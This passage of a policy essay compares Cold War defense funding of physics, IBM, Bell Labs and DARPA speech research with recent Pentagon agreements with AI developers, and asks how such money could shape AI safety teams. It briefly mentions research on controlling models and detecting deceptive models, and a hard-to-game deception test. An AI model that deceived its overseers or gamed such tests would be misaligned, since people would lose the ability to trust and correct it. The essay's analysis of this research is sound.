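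In an industry where the government pays for $1 billion of research and companies pay for $4 billion, an extra $100 million of public money would lead companies to spend an extra $200 million to $240 million. The dollar amount depends heavily on how much the government and companies already spend. The estimate is therefore almost useless for a company like OpenAI, whose first Pentagon commitment of $2 million was an increase from nearly nothing. That increase could be enormous as a percentage, and it would be unreasonable to expect private research to rise in proportion.

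The finding by Moretti and colleagues weakens the simple argument that defense work must take away from a developer's own research because people and money are limited. Across the industries they studied, companies found more of both. But they measured how much research companies did, not what it was about. A developer with 1,000 researchers, 50 of whom study how to control its models, could take defense money and grow to 1,060 researchers while moving 20 of the 50 to a military product. The economists would correctly record more private research, but the control team would have shrunk from 50 people to 30.

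### How far the comparison holds

Cold War agencies often paid for much of the research they affected. The AI agreements are tiny beside the companies that signed them.

| Who did the research | When | How much the government paid |
|---|---|---|
| University physicists (basic research) | 1954 | 98% of funding, from defense-related agencies |
| The whole US computer field | Before 1960 | About three-quarters of funding |
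| IBM | 1950s | More than half of research and development |
| IBM | 1963 | About 35% of research and development |
| Bell Laboratories (transistors) | 1950s | About 25% of the research |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About 1% of revenue, if the Pentagon paid its full ceiling |

The last row uses revenue instead of research spending, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. A physicist in 1954 who disliked the military's priorities had almost no other source of funding, while OpenAI would lose very little of its revenue if its Pentagon agreement ended.

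Forman's argument therefore fits the AI developers best if their customers and investors are treated as the patrons, since they now provide most of the money, as defense agencies did for physics. If patrons shape research in the way Forman believed, commercial products should influence safety teams more than military missions do. The people who left OpenAI in 2024 described commercial pressure of this kind.

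AT&T is a closer match to a modern AI developer than a university is, because it had a huge civilian business. The National Research Council found that Cold War needs had little influence on telecommunications research, most of which AT&T did itself for civilian purposes. Yet the Pentagon paid for about a quarter of the transistor research at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The company as a whole could follow its own plans even though one important group depended heavily on military funding.

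This is a reason to be careful about dismissing the AI contracts as too small to matter. They should be compared with the budget of the team that does the work. A contract too small to affect OpenAI's finances could still exceed the company's budget for studying deceptive models, though this would matter only if the money went to the team doing that research.

#### What a customer can specify

The military also changed computing by buying machines. In 1955 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore ordered a supercomputer and required bidders to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes. A few years earlier, IBM had built its 701 computer partly because it expected the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories to buy at least one each. A handful of sales could affect a company's designs because such machines had so few other buyers.

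Today's developers have many other buyers, so a military specification should have less influence on their main models. It might still influence them if it required something civilian customers would also pay for, such as agents that reliably report what they failed to do. If only the Pentagon wanted a feature, the developer would more likely build a separate government version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. The laboratories got transistors because they asked for them, but the public parts of the AI agreements contain no comparable demand for control over the models.

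#### Tests that companies adopt without a contract

DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984 and avoided its earlier mistake by agreeing on the tests with researchers in advance. It held yearly evaluations with the government's standards bureau, using carefully designed tasks. AT&T, the University of Cambridge and a French laboratory took part, along with DARPA's contractors. Everyone could see which methods worked best, and those methods spread quickly into products.

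Of the historical examples, this one probably applies best to AI developers, because it did not depend on paying for most of the research. Companies joined because the results were useful and respected. If DARPA's current university program produced a test for deception that was hard to game, developers might adopt it for similar reasons, with or without a defense contract.

The same influence could do harm. The National Research Council notes that the speech evaluations may have narrowed the range of methods researchers tried, and that critics saw this as a symptom of DARPA's move away from basic research. A military benchmark that penalized refusals could spread just as quickly, and developers might train their public models to do well on it.

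#### Where dependence remains

The Mansfield years showed that the terms of a grant can matter as much as its size, a lesson that applies most directly to universities. According to the National Research Council, federal money has paid for the vast majority of university research in computing. An academic group that studies AI control with defense funding may therefore have little choice but to comply if the funder starts asking for quick military results. A large developer can refuse the terms, as Anthropic did.

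Anthropic's refusal was expensive because the Pentagon threatened the company's other business, not because Anthropic needed the Pentagon's research money. The history of physics and early AI is a poor guide to this kind of pressure. Military funders in those fields could withhold grants, but accounts of them describe no similar attempt to cut a company off from its other customers.

Dependence on military funding also made research fields vulnerable when the money or the market changed. Kaiser found that the number of new physics doctorates grew twice as fast after the war as the number in all other fields combined, and later fell more sharply than in any of them. In the 1980s, the Strategic Computing Program helped create a market for expensive computers designed to run LISP, then the main programming language for AI. Cheaper workstations soon undercut these machines, and the industry collapsed.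 A frontier developer with commercial revenue is much less exposed if the government changes its mind, though a safety project that relied on secret information from one agency could still stop suddenly if the agency withdrew access.

#### How long the effects took

Effects on research could take decades to appear. James and Janet Baker worked on DARPA's first speech program as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon. They used statistics about which words tend to follow one another, while most of their colleagues tried to give the computer rules of grammar and facts about the speaker. The Bakers finished their doctorates in 1975, founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and won the first of several new DARPA contracts in 1986. In July 1997 they launched software that could take dictation at a natural pace with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

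AI research moves much faster now, so a useful result from a defense project might reach products within months. But the Pentagon's oldest direct agreement with a frontier developer dates only from June 2025. Some of the DARPA managers who ended the first speech program after five years thought it had failed.
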